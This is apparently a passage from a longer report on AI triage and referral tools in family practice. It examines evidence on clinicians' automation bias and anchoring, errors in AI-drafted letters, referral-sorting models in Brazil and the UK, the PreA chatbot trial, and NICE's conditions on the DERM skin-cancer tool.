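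Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI's predictions helps clinicians diagnose patients. According to the medical news site MDedge, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and showed them nine written cases. The participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and about half of them saw an explanation with the AI's prediction. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a sound model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. With the biased model, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging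 bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Later work offers little evidence that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the scan behind its prediction. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Alamoudi and colleagues are more hopeful about well-designed explanations, such as a short list of the symptoms that raised the urgency. In the British system that Wilson and colleagues studied, an auditor could work out afterwards which rules had produced a suggestion, but the person approving it saw no explanation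 at the time.

The most useful experiment for family practice is a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), in which Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 33 GPs, 148 doctors training to be GPs and 78 medical students. Participants saw each photograph for 30 seconds and chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities presented as an AI's. A researcher had made up the probabilities so that the "AI" was right on 18 photographs and wrong on three.

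Overall the advice helped, raising accuracy from 64% to 75%. On the three photographs with wrong advice it did the opposite:

| Clinical experience | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

After seeing the advice, the participants gave 777 answers on those three photographs and got 192 right, a catch rate of 25%. Before seeing it, they had been right 322 times, and they gave up 174 of those right answers. Their average confidence was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after.

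The three photographs were harder than the rest even without AI, so some of the low catch rate reflects difficult cases. But the design probably also made the result too favourable, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A GP who opens a request usually sees the software's rating at the same time as the patient's words, and has no earlier opinion to defend.

A newer experiment comes closer to triage because most of its participants were nurses. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 doctors each read 21 short cases and chose whether to accept or reject the AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the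 correct ones.

They did so even though the screen showed them after every case whether the AI had been right, and awarded or deducted points. They also reported trusting the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, so many of them seem to have accepted the recommendations despite some doubt. If a practice surveys its staff about trust, a sceptical answer may therefore not mean that they check the AI's recommendations.

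The study was a small pilot with no group working without AI. The researchers recruited participants from a paid online panel and did not verify their qualifications. The 50% is also a generous estimate of the catch rate, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, and a person who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to find the right answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 that bears on whether training could solve the problem. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers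 had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about twice as large. The doctors also had more than twelve minutes per case, much longer than in a typical English triage session. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result is better evidence about the doctors than about the model.

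The bias can be reduced. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points in a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and a newer model.

### Anchoring on the label

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first label or explanation a person sees. It overlaps with automation bias, but the label doesn't have to come from a machine. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) lists a triage label, an early test result and another clinician's first impression among the typical anchors in medicine.

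The best evidence comes from real patients. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) analysed 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the American health service for veterans, all by patients with heart failure who had come in short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. Usually it was something like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1% of visits the nurse also mentioned heart failure.

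The doctors could find the heart failure in the record whether or not the nurse's note mentioned it. But when the note did mention it, they tested 8.8% of patients for an embolism, compared with 13.4% when it did not. When they did test for an embolism, they did so about 15 minutes later. They also ordered the blood test for worsening heart failure more often. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, other illnesses, heart rate and several risk factors, and compare visits to the same doctor.

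About the same share of patients turned out to have an embolism within 30 days whether or not the nurse had mentioned heart failure (1.2% with the mention and 1.1% without). The mention seems to have led doctors to test less without indicating a lower risk.

Ly and colleagues conclude that the label delayed diagnosis, since doctors found fewer embolisms during the visit itself when the note mentioned heart failure. This evidence is weak because only about 4,400 visits had the mention, and an unadjusted rate of 0.05% means doctors found roughly two embolisms during those visits. At the other group's rate, they would have found about ten. The evidence for a difference in testing is much stronger because it rests on hundreds of patients.

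Ly and colleagues can't rule out that the doctor may be anchoring on what the patient says. Patients who tell the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tell the doctor the same. This makes little practical difference for AI triage, because the software also builds its label from what the patient says.

This finding from an emergency department may not carry over directly to a GP practice. The emergency doctors had the patient in front of them and could order a scan within the hour, yet the note still appears to have mattered. A GP practice reviewer sorting online requests has less information to check the label against. When the GP sees the patient, an examination and perhaps years of acquaintance can correct a wrong first impression, though long acquaintance can also bias the GP's judgement ("he always worries about his chest"). A quarter of an hour's delay in testing is minor in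 hospital, but if a GP doesn't think of the dangerous diagnosis during the appointment, the next opportunity may be when the patient comes back.

The nurse's note also named a disease, whereas many triage tools give only an urgency level. The Swedish tool lists possible diagnoses, so it is closer to what Ly and colleagues studied. One professional told Steerling and colleagues that the tool could leave patients convinced of a wrong diagnosis, and that changing their minds was then hard and could lead to conflict.

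Urgency labels also affect staff's decisions, even without AI, though this isn't anchoring in the strict sense. To prepare for the AI suggestions, the developer in Wilson and colleagues' study replaced eight time-based labels, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label corresponded to a new one, so the proportions at each level of urgency should have stayed about the same, but they shifted significantly while the algorithm was still switched off.

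### Errors that are rare

In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is a particular problem for anyone checking requests that software has rated routine.

Based on the PATCHS figures, the software would miss 4 to 10 urgent cases in every 1,000 requests. With the false-alarm rate of one in ten assumed earlier, it would rate about 850 of the 1,000 as routine. Of those, one in every 85 would be urgent at the lower sensitivity and about one in every 210 at the higher. For the doctor with 300 requests a day, that means one to three urgent requests among the roughly 255 rated routine.

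As triage software becomes more sensitive, it puts fewer urgent patients in the routine pile. But the family doctor reviewing that pile then has even less reason to expect an urgent patient there, and may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

None of the experiments on automation bias reproduces these conditions. The advice was wrong in 14% of the Swedish eardrum photographs, in half of the flawed set of cases in Pakistan and in 52% of the cases that Choudhury and colleagues used. Participants who meet an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, so the real catch rate could well be lower than 25% or 50%. On the other hand, researchers deliberately choose plausible errors, and some real errors will be obvious to anyone.

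The veterans' data suggest how hard a rare diagnosis is to find, even without a misleading label. Doctors diagnosed an embolism in about 1.1% of all the patients within 30 days, but in only 0.23% during the visit, which is about one in five of the total. Ly and colleagues assume that the clots found within 30 days were already there when the patient came in, which won't be true of every one. Rarity is also only part of the difficulty, because heart failure and a clot cause similar symptoms.

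### False alarms and the reviewer's time

A cautious tool misses fewer urgent patients but creates more work for the people who are supposed to catch its remaining errors. Some professionals Larsson and colleagues interviewed thought their tool was so cautious that it sent people with mild or unclear symptoms to unnecessary appointments.

In the same illustrative example of 300 requests a day, a tool that flags one in ten routine requests would produce about 28 false alarms and 18 correct flags. If each false alarm led to a ten-minute appointment that day, a doctor would spend more than four and a half hours on them. The obvious way to make up that time is to spend less of it on the routine requests. False alarms may also lead staff to take the flags less seriously, including the correct ones.

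The evidence that workload lowers the catch rate in this setting comes mostly from interviews. Steerling and colleagues heard that a large amount of information, together with time pressure, encouraged what they call "blind trust". One professional described a blindness unrelated to trust in the machine, in which a doctor who receives too much information falls back on the usual routine and the patient leaves feeling that nobody listened. In an editorial on the Jabbour experiment, Khera and colleagues also expected time pressure to worsen automation bias, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

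Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did not settle this, though an experiment could. They gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the design can't separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the cases.

Some practices in Wilson and colleagues' study coped with too many requests by closing the online form after a short period or once it had received a set number. That gives the reviewer more time per request, but some patients find the form closed.

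### When clinicians overrule the software

In the Swedish interviews, professionals said they validated or adjusted the output, whereas the experiments might suggest that staff accept whatever appears on the screen. One told Steerling and colleagues that the output "often has nothing to do with reality". A GP told Larsson and colleagues that the suggestions sometimes made things easier, "but I don't rely on it". A nurse still looked things up in the guidelines from an earlier job in the national triage service, whatever the tool had suggested.

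Staff had reasons to be sceptical. Some patients said they had not understood the questions, others skipped questions that seemed irrelevant, and a patient's condition could change between the form and the call. One patient admitted to exaggerating to move up the queue. Staff who know this happens can allow for it, which the software mostly can't. Staff also noticed problems that didn't fit a medical questionnaire, such as a patient with physical symptoms whose real problem was something else.

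The two Swedish papers should count as one piece of evidence, though. Both report interviews with 14 professionals with the same mix of occupations, held from February to April 2023 in one paper and from March to May 2023 in the other, so they very probably draw on the same interviews. What people say about their own checking is also weak evidence of how well they check, since a radiologist in the mammography experiment would probably also have said that the final judgement was their own.

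Experience seems to help, but less than the professionals who spoke to Steerling and colleagues believed. They said long experience was necessary to prevent blind trust. In the eardrum experiment, the most experienced doctors were right more often than anyone else when the advice was wrong, mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, slightly more than it lowered the students'.

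Overruling the software can also introduce an error. In Hedman and colleagues' counts, participants saw correct advice 1,530 times after first choosing a wrong diagnosis, and still gave a wrong answer 746 times. The paper's counts and percentages don't quite agree for the photographs with correct advice, so the true share may be below a half. Specialists also overrule correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a hospital study of a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, reports that examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than others to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

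So neither a high nor a low override rate proves that review is good. A practice needs to know how often staff were right when they disagreed with the software. Wilson and colleagues compared triage decisions before and after the AI suggestions arrived, timed the staff and interviewed them. They found that the suggestions could save time, depending on how a practice had worked before, and found no evidence that accuracy had improved or worsened. They don't report how often staff changed a suggestion. The evaluation also took place during a busy winter, and some of the practices hardly used the new features.

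Reviewers in the experiments could not phone the patient, open old records or do a physical examination. Their catch rates are therefore a better guide to the check at the sorting stage, where a person rereads the same few lines the software had, than to the consultation. Once the man on the stairs sees a GP who asks about his family, his father's heart attack at 55 is likely to come up, and the routine label will probably matter much less.

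A reviewer who spots a danger also needs to know what to do about it. A psychologist told Larsson and colleagues about a patient who had answered yes to the tool's question about suicidal thoughts. The psychologist understood the answer but did not know the procedure for such a patient and had to call a manager.

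## From family doctor to specialist: referral letters, AI sorting of referrals and the reply

Suppose the GP suspects angina and refers the man who gets chest tightness on the stairs to a heart clinic. People who have never met him then decide how long he can safely wait, based mostly on what the GP wrote. If the letter leaves out an important clue, they have little chance of noticing.

### What the letter has to carry

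The referral letter has to tell a specialist who may not know the patient how urgent the problem is and what the GP wants from them. For the man on the stairs, it needs to include what brings on the tightness, how long he has had it, his father's heart attack at 55, his medicines and any test results. Letters to NHS mental health teams also describe risks such as self-harm, according to *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (2024). If the team already knows the patient, it can check the letter against its own notes.

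In Brazil's public health system, a doctor reviews requests for specialist care and may deny one because the GP could manage the problem or because the request contains too little information, according to *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025). A patient who badly needs a specialist can therefore be turned down because the referral letter lacked detail.

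Making letters longer helps only partly, since the specialist then has to find the important line. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) compares templates that specialists use for consultation requests with templates written by language models. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, covered 92% of the specialists' items with no length limit, but only 60% when limited to the original length. It was much better at listing what might matter than at choosing what mattered most. The specialists weren't entirely consistent either. When they rated the AI templates, they marked more items as necessary than their own templates contained.

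Software can also check a letter before anyone acts on it. Imperial College Healthcare, an NHS trust in London, uses an OpenAI model to compare fracture clinic referrals with local rules on clinical details, scans and choice of clinic. *Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Virtual Fracture Clinic System* covers every referral from 18 December 2025 to 26 March 2026. All of them went through the check, so there is no comparison group to show how much it helped. Checking that a letter is complete also doesn't establish that its facts are true.

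*Smarter referrals* (Lillis and Yogarajan, 2025), an opinion piece from New Zealand, argues for using AI earlier, while the GP is still deciding whether to refer, to which specialty and with what information. It has no data of its own, but the argument is reasonable because at that stage the GP can still ask the patient for any missing information.

### How a drafting error becomes an accepted fact

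Some GPs now use software that transcribes the consultation, turns it into a note and drafts the referral letter from that note. *For the record* points out that deciding what to leave out takes judgement. An AI draft can read fluently while missing something that would change the patient's care.

Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment. If letters had the same error rate and the errors fell at random, a 20-sentence letter would have about a one in eight chance of containing an invention that could affect care. This estimate is rough because the study pooled 18 set-ups, some of which were surely better than others.

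Suppose the man tells his GP "my dad had his at 55" and taps his chest. The software records the words but not the gesture, and writes "no family history of heart disease" in the draft letter. The GP was in the room and could correct this, but a busy GP may skim a letter that looks finished. Nobody who handles the letter after the GP signs it has heard the conversation.

The specialist has good reason to believe a signed letter, and would assume that the GP had asked about family history. In this respect the invented "no family history" does more damage than an omission, which might have prompted a careful specialist to ask. The specialist's reply may then repeat the statement, and the practice files it. A later doctor, or a program that summarises the record, finds the same statement in letters from two doctors. The letters look like independent confirmation, although the specialist copied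 the statement from the GP's letter.

Tests of AI drafting rarely reproduce this sequence. Rattananan (2025), in *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters*, had ChatGPT write 50 letters from five standard scenarios. A written scenario provides clinical facts instead of the patient's own account, so such a test misses any errors that arise in the consultation.

### Sorting patients by their letters

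Specialists who sort referrals by hand often make mistakes. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, cites a series of patients with joint and immune diseases in which the urgency changed in almost half of cases after a specialist saw the patient. About one in six truly urgent patients had been rated too low at the referral stage. Clinicians who prioritise identical referrals disagree on roughly a third of them.

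Software can check the code or flag that a person has given a referral. Chilean law sets maximum waits for 85 health problems, so someone has to read each referral and decide whether the law covers it. A patient whose referral gets the wrong code joins a much slower list. *Supporting the classification of patients in public hospitals in Chile* describes a trained model that hospital staff used voluntarily for seven months, which led to the correction of 87 misclassified patients. The count doesn't include errors the model missed, but each of the 87 had already got past a human check.

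Ranking referrals by urgency is harder. Roberts tested this with 20 referrals that a rheumatologist had made up to resemble real ones. Four rheumatologists rated the longest safe wait for each on a five-level scale from one day to twelve months. At first, all four chose the same level for only half the referrals, but they then conferred and agreed on an answer for each. Twenty-three language models rated every referral three times with short instructions and three times with detailed ones. The best models matched the specialists' agreed answer on 18 of the 20.

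With only 20 cases, a model that gets 18 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and the best score among 23 models was probably partly luck. For eight referrals, either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct. Some models still under-triaged patients, including some that otherwise did well.

The detailed instructions brought small, cheap models up to roughly the level of large ones. They also set a policy, which was to choose the longest wait that would not endanger the patient's life or a vital organ, and to ignore pain and any psychological or social effects. A clinic might well want that, but a GP who stresses how much pain the patient is in would need to know that the software ignores it.

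The specialists in this experiment read the same letters as the models. If a letter had left out the crucial fact, both the specialists and the models would have missed it, and the test would have counted the model's answer as correct. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also used invented letters, 100 of them, about problems of the eyelids and eye sockets. To find out how often a model under-triages real patients, researchers would have to compare its ratings with what the specialist eventually found.

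### Brazil's referral model

In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, doctors known as gatekeepers compare each GP's referral request with a written protocol and either authorise it or ask for more information. Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, developed a neural network to make the same choice, using 45,039 past referrals in five specialties. They then tested it on 1,750 referrals from another centre, where two experienced doctors had already decided which deserved immediate authorisation.

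Sensitivity has a different meaning here from the one used so far, because the model doesn't rate urgency. It is the share of referrals deserving authorisation that got it, which was 54% for the model and 90% for the gatekeepers. Specificity, the share of the other referrals that were correctly held back, was 80% for the model and 34% for the gatekeepers. For every 1,000 referrals, that works out as follows:

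| Outcome per 1,000 referrals | Gatekeepers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, and deserved it | 293 | 177 |
| Held back, but deserved authorisation | 34 | 150 |
| Authorised, but needed more information | 444 | 134 |
| Held back, and needed more information | 229 | 539 |

The model made the right choice in 72% of cases and the gatekeepers in 52%, but it did so by holding back far more referrals, including 150 that should have gone straight through. Vergara and colleagues note that these patients face another round of questions, which is less serious than a refusal. The extra round could still matter for someone with an undiagnosed cancer.

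They suggest letting the model authorise the referrals it accepts and leaving the rest to people. They estimate that it could immediately authorise 22,000 of the state's 72,000 monthly referrals. The 150 would lose little under that arrangement, since a gatekeeper would read their letters anyway. The model's errors would mostly lead to unnecessary specialist visits, which lengthen the queue for everyone else.

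The two doctors who set the standard agreed on only 80% of the referrals before discussing them, so some of the errors in the table are debatable. The study looked back at old decisions, so the model did not affect anyone's care. It measured only how accurately the model classified referrals, although Alamoudi and colleagues cite it as evidence that the Brazilian system made referrals more appropriate.

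A randomised trial is now recruiting. Its registry entry, in TrialX's *Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, describes a system that has more than 172,000 pending referrals and authorises nearly 70% of referrals automatically, often without a clinical check. For many patients, then, the alternative to the AI model is no review at all, which makes a mediocre model more attractive.

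The trial is due to enrol 934 participants. It excludes referrals with attached files and those where the model's confidence in its decision is below 80%, according to Veeva's *Efficacy of artificial intelligence for gatekeeping in referrals to specialized care*, so its results will apply to the clearer letters. The main outcome, according to Syfrah's copy of the entry, is the share of referrals with a final decision within six months. A system could increase that share by making quick but wrong decisions. A secondary outcome, how long high-risk patients wait for a consultation, will be more informative about safety. The expected completion date is December 2029.

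### A chatbot that questions the patient first: the PreA trial

Software can also interview the patient shortly before the specialist does. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital without seeing a family doctor, and PreA does some of that doctor's work. It takes a history, suggests up to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, proposes tests and writes a referral report.

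The researchers approached people in hospital waiting rooms and randomly assigned them to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist as usual. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, and specialists about 15 seconds reading its report.

The average consultation fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14 among patients who used PreA alone. Patients' ratings of how easy it was to communicate rose from 3.44 to 3.99 on a five-point scale, and specialists' ratings of how much the report helped rose from 1.73 to 3.69. Help from staff made no significant difference to any of these results.

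The specialists' rating is the weakest of the three, because in the usual-care group the report they rated contained only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that almost any structured report would beat that. A GP's letter would be a fairer comparison for England. Basu also notes that patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings. The consultation times are more reliable because they come from hospital and software records. The specialist saved about 76 seconds, but the patient spent three and a half minutes typing or talking.

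More importantly for safety, the trial didn't measure whether patients got the right diagnosis, came back with the same problem or suffered harm. A shorter consultation might mean that the doctor had the facts sooner or asked fewer questions. The second possibility deserves attention because the consultations lasted under five minutes.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions. Specialists saw the report on the patient's phone, so they couldn't paste it into their notes. The researchers trained a program to distinguish notes on PreA patients from notes on the other patients, and it did no better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence against anchoring on the chatbot's suggestions, because the notes as a whole would look almost the same if a wrong suggestion misled the doctor in one consultation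 out of 50.

The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 67% of cases and clearly disagreed in fewer than 6%. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. Agreement would be high if the chatbot was usually right, but also if doctors tended to follow it. An experiment with planted errors, like those used to study automation bias, could distinguish between these explanations.

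### DERM: when software clears a suspected skin cancer

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, can take a patient off the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the case. After a GP refers someone with a suspicious mole or patch of skin, staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. The software then gives it one of seven labels, choosing the most serious that fits. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the pictures and decides what to do. If the label is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with a result and advice on what to watch for.

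The appeal of AI sorting is clear in dermatology. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of those urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that about 120,000 patients in England did not get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the 28-day standard in 2023/24.

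#### How accurate it is

Data that the company collected from NHS services put DERM's sensitivity at 97% for skin cancer in general and 95% for melanoma, one of the most dangerous kinds. The dataset covers 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them had both a recent version of the software and a known final outcome. NICE also looked at two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Comparison | Cancers detected: DERM | Cancers detected: dermatologists | Non-cancers cleared: DERM | Non-cancers cleared: dermatologists |
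|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists viewing photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but it may still miss more, because neither study comparing them tested for equivalence. In the first study, DERM's true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 85%. The second shows a clear disadvantage for DERM, since dermatologists who saw the patient could rule out cancer in many more harmless lesions.

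A more flattering figure has been widely reported. Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool*, gives a negative predictive value of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease, here melanoma, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If one patient in 100 had melanoma, clearing people at random would give a value of 99%. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* explains that the dermatologists' figure comes from a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies. The two percentages can be compared fairly only if melanoma was equally common in those studies and among DERM's patients.

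About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for the DERM software, for instance because they are under a nail, hidden by hair or on the palm or sole. A doctor still has to assess these, so the software can reduce only part of the workload.

#### Who checks the lesions it clears

NICE's consultation draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024) called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 allows its use for three years while the company and the NHS gather evidence. A healthcare professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin, and services must monitor accuracy. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

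For other patients, NHS England suggests that a new site consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first and move to "autonomous use" once there is "local confidence" in how the site uses it. NHS England doesn't define how much confidence is enough. After that, no clinician routinely looks at a lesion that DERM has labelled benign in a patient with white skin, although audits of cleared cases could still find mistakes.

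When clinicians at two NHS trusts checked the cases that DERM had marked for discharge, they overturned 40% to 50% of them. Most of those patients can't have had cancer. NICE reports an estimate that clinician review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Out of 1,000 suitable lesions, 60 of them cancers, DERM would miss three cancers and the reviewer would catch 60% of those, or about two. If DERM cleared 70% of the harmless lesions, as it did at one of the trusts, the reviewer would have to bring back roughly 260 to 330 patients to find those two cancers.

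The result is only approximate because these numbers come from different evaluations, but it shows why both sides of the argument can sound reasonable. The extra check costs £8.20 per referral when NHS staff do it and probably finds some cancers, but it also returns hundreds of healthy people to the queue that DERM was supposed to shorten. The reviewers here behaved quite differently from the participants in the automation bias experiments, perhaps because in a real clinic a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

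#### The dermatologists' objections

The British Association of Dermatologists (2021) welcomed AI that was properly regulated and governed. It later wrote letters criticising the use of AI for urgent referrals, and the company Skin Analytics answered them publicly. In its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022), Skin Analytics accepts that the association had constructive concerns but accuses it of taking a position without informing itself properly. In its second reply, *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), the company points to the 17,454 patients in one quarter who had waited more than four weeks for a first assessment after an urgent skin cancer referral.

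Clinical experts who advised NICE objected that DERM recognises only certain kinds of harmless lesion, whereas a dermatologist might diagnose an inflammatory disease and start treatment at the same visit. A patient whom DERM clears of cancer may still need a dermatologist, and then joins the slower, routine queue. If many patients do, DERM frees less of dermatologists' time than it appears to, because it moves work from the urgent list to the routine one. NICE's committee accepted that this was uncertain and asked for data on both services.

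The experts also pointed out that a dermatologist who sees the patient can examine the rest of the skin and find a cancer that the GP didn't notice. They conceded that services are currently too stretched for full examinations, which weakens the objection for now. But a service that ends face-to-face visits loses the chance to bring those examinations back.

There is little evidence on patients with darker skin. One of the two comparison studies included no black patients, and in the other they made up 1%. Skin Analytics' more recent data showed no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but the committee thought the numbers were too small to rely on. The company replied that doctors also do worse with these patients, who more often end up on routine waiting lists. If so, human review may protect them less than the guidance assumes.

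Supporters of DERM mainly point to the shortage of specialist capacity. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, one person who commented on the draft argued that consultants can't take more patients and training new ones takes too long, so AI is the only option left. This argument is strong where everyone would otherwise face a long wait, but weaker where a good photographic service already exists, because NICE found that DERM might clear about as many harmless lesions as dermatologists who view photographs.

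*Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, by DERM's maker Skin Analytics, describes the tool as "authorised to independently make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight". That fairly describes its certification as a medical device, but NICE's conditions on NHS use are stricter. Once DERM has cleared a patient, catching a missed cancer depends largely on the patient noticing that the mole is still changing and going back to the GP. Lay members of NICE's committee worried about the opposite problem, that people who don't trust the result will go back anyway.

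### Waiting, rejection and the reply

A patient can also come to harm when everyone has judged the referral correctly but the appointment never happens. *Optimizing New Patient Self-Scheduling Pathways with AI/ML* (2025), a project proposal from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that about half of referrals at leading American academic centres are never completed, and attributes this mainly to bottlenecks in booking and triage. The proposal takes the figure from other work and argues for a new tool, so the number is best treated as a sign that the problem is large. It also can't be applied to England, where referrals and booking work differently.

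Sometimes the patient sees the specialist but the GP never hears the outcome. Many referrals in Brazil end without a letter back to the GP, according to *Telemedicine as support for primary care referrals to neurologists*. In England, published response times for advice requests measure how quickly specialists answer, but not whether anyone acts on the answer.

AI can also introduce errors into the reply. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinic letters, found only seven studies. Average accuracy was high, but in one study it ranged from 10% to 90%, and the software sometimes added guidance not discussed in the consultation. None of the studies measured harm to patients. An invented instruction to the GP might lead to a needless test, but a missing one is more dangerous because the specialist believes the GP will do something the GP was never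 asked to do.

While the man on the stairs waits, the GP and the specialist may each assume the other is monitoring him, since the specialist hasn't met him and the GP may feel that the hospital has taken over. Staff made a similar assumption in the skin cancer case that HSSIB investigated. Whoever is legally responsible during the wait, the man is the only person sure to notice if the tightness starts coming on at rest. The GP therefore has to provide safety-netting, which means telling him what change should prompt him to seek help, how quickly and from whom.

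His place in the queue also reflects his condition on the day the GP wrote the letter. In Porto Alegre, the capital of Rio Grande do Sul, the average wait for a neurologist was 342 days in December 2018, so specialists there were seeing patients whose letters were nearly a year old. *Access to specialized outpatient care* reports that Brazil's regulation centres monitor waiting times, but a waiting time doesn't show whether a patient has got worse. Neither a specialist nor a ranking model can move him up the list unless someone sends new information.

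A rejected referral goes back to the GP, ideally with advice. *Teleregulation in Gastroenterology and the Bottleneck of Specialized Health Care*, for example, describes remote review of referrals in Brazil, which ends in either an appointment or a specialist's guidance to the GP. The GP then has to read the reply, decide whether to accept it and tell the patient.

A rejection needs to make clear whether the clinic has decided that the patient doesn't need a specialist or can't tell from the letter. Otherwise the GP may mistake a request for more information for a clinical opinion, and reassure a patient whose case nobody has properly assessed. Vergara and colleagues' model sorts letters into just two groups and doesn't identify what is missing, so a person still has to write that in the reply. If the heart clinic returns the man's letter to ask for a heart tracing, and the practice files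 it as an ordinary reply, he could wait weeks for an appointment that nobody is going to book.

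## How errors survive or get caught across several links

When the software wrongly rates a patient as routine, a receptionist, a GP or a specialist may still notice the mistake. How much safer three checks are than one depends on whether the patient reaches these people and whether they tend to miss the same patients. A worked example helps to separate these effects, using illustrative numbers that don't describe any real product or practice.

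### From 10,000 requests to the patients nobody catches

Suppose 10,000 patients send in requests and 200 of them, or 2%, need urgent care. Software with 90% sensitivity rates 180 of the 200 as urgent and the other 20 as routine. What happens to those 20 depends on how the practice checks the software's ratings:

| How the practice checks | Catch rate for the 20 | Urgent patients still rated routine |
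|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every request and judges it afresh | 50% | 10 |
| A person reviews every request but anchors on the "routine" label | 20% | 16 |
| A person reviews only the requests flagged as urgent | 0% | 20 |

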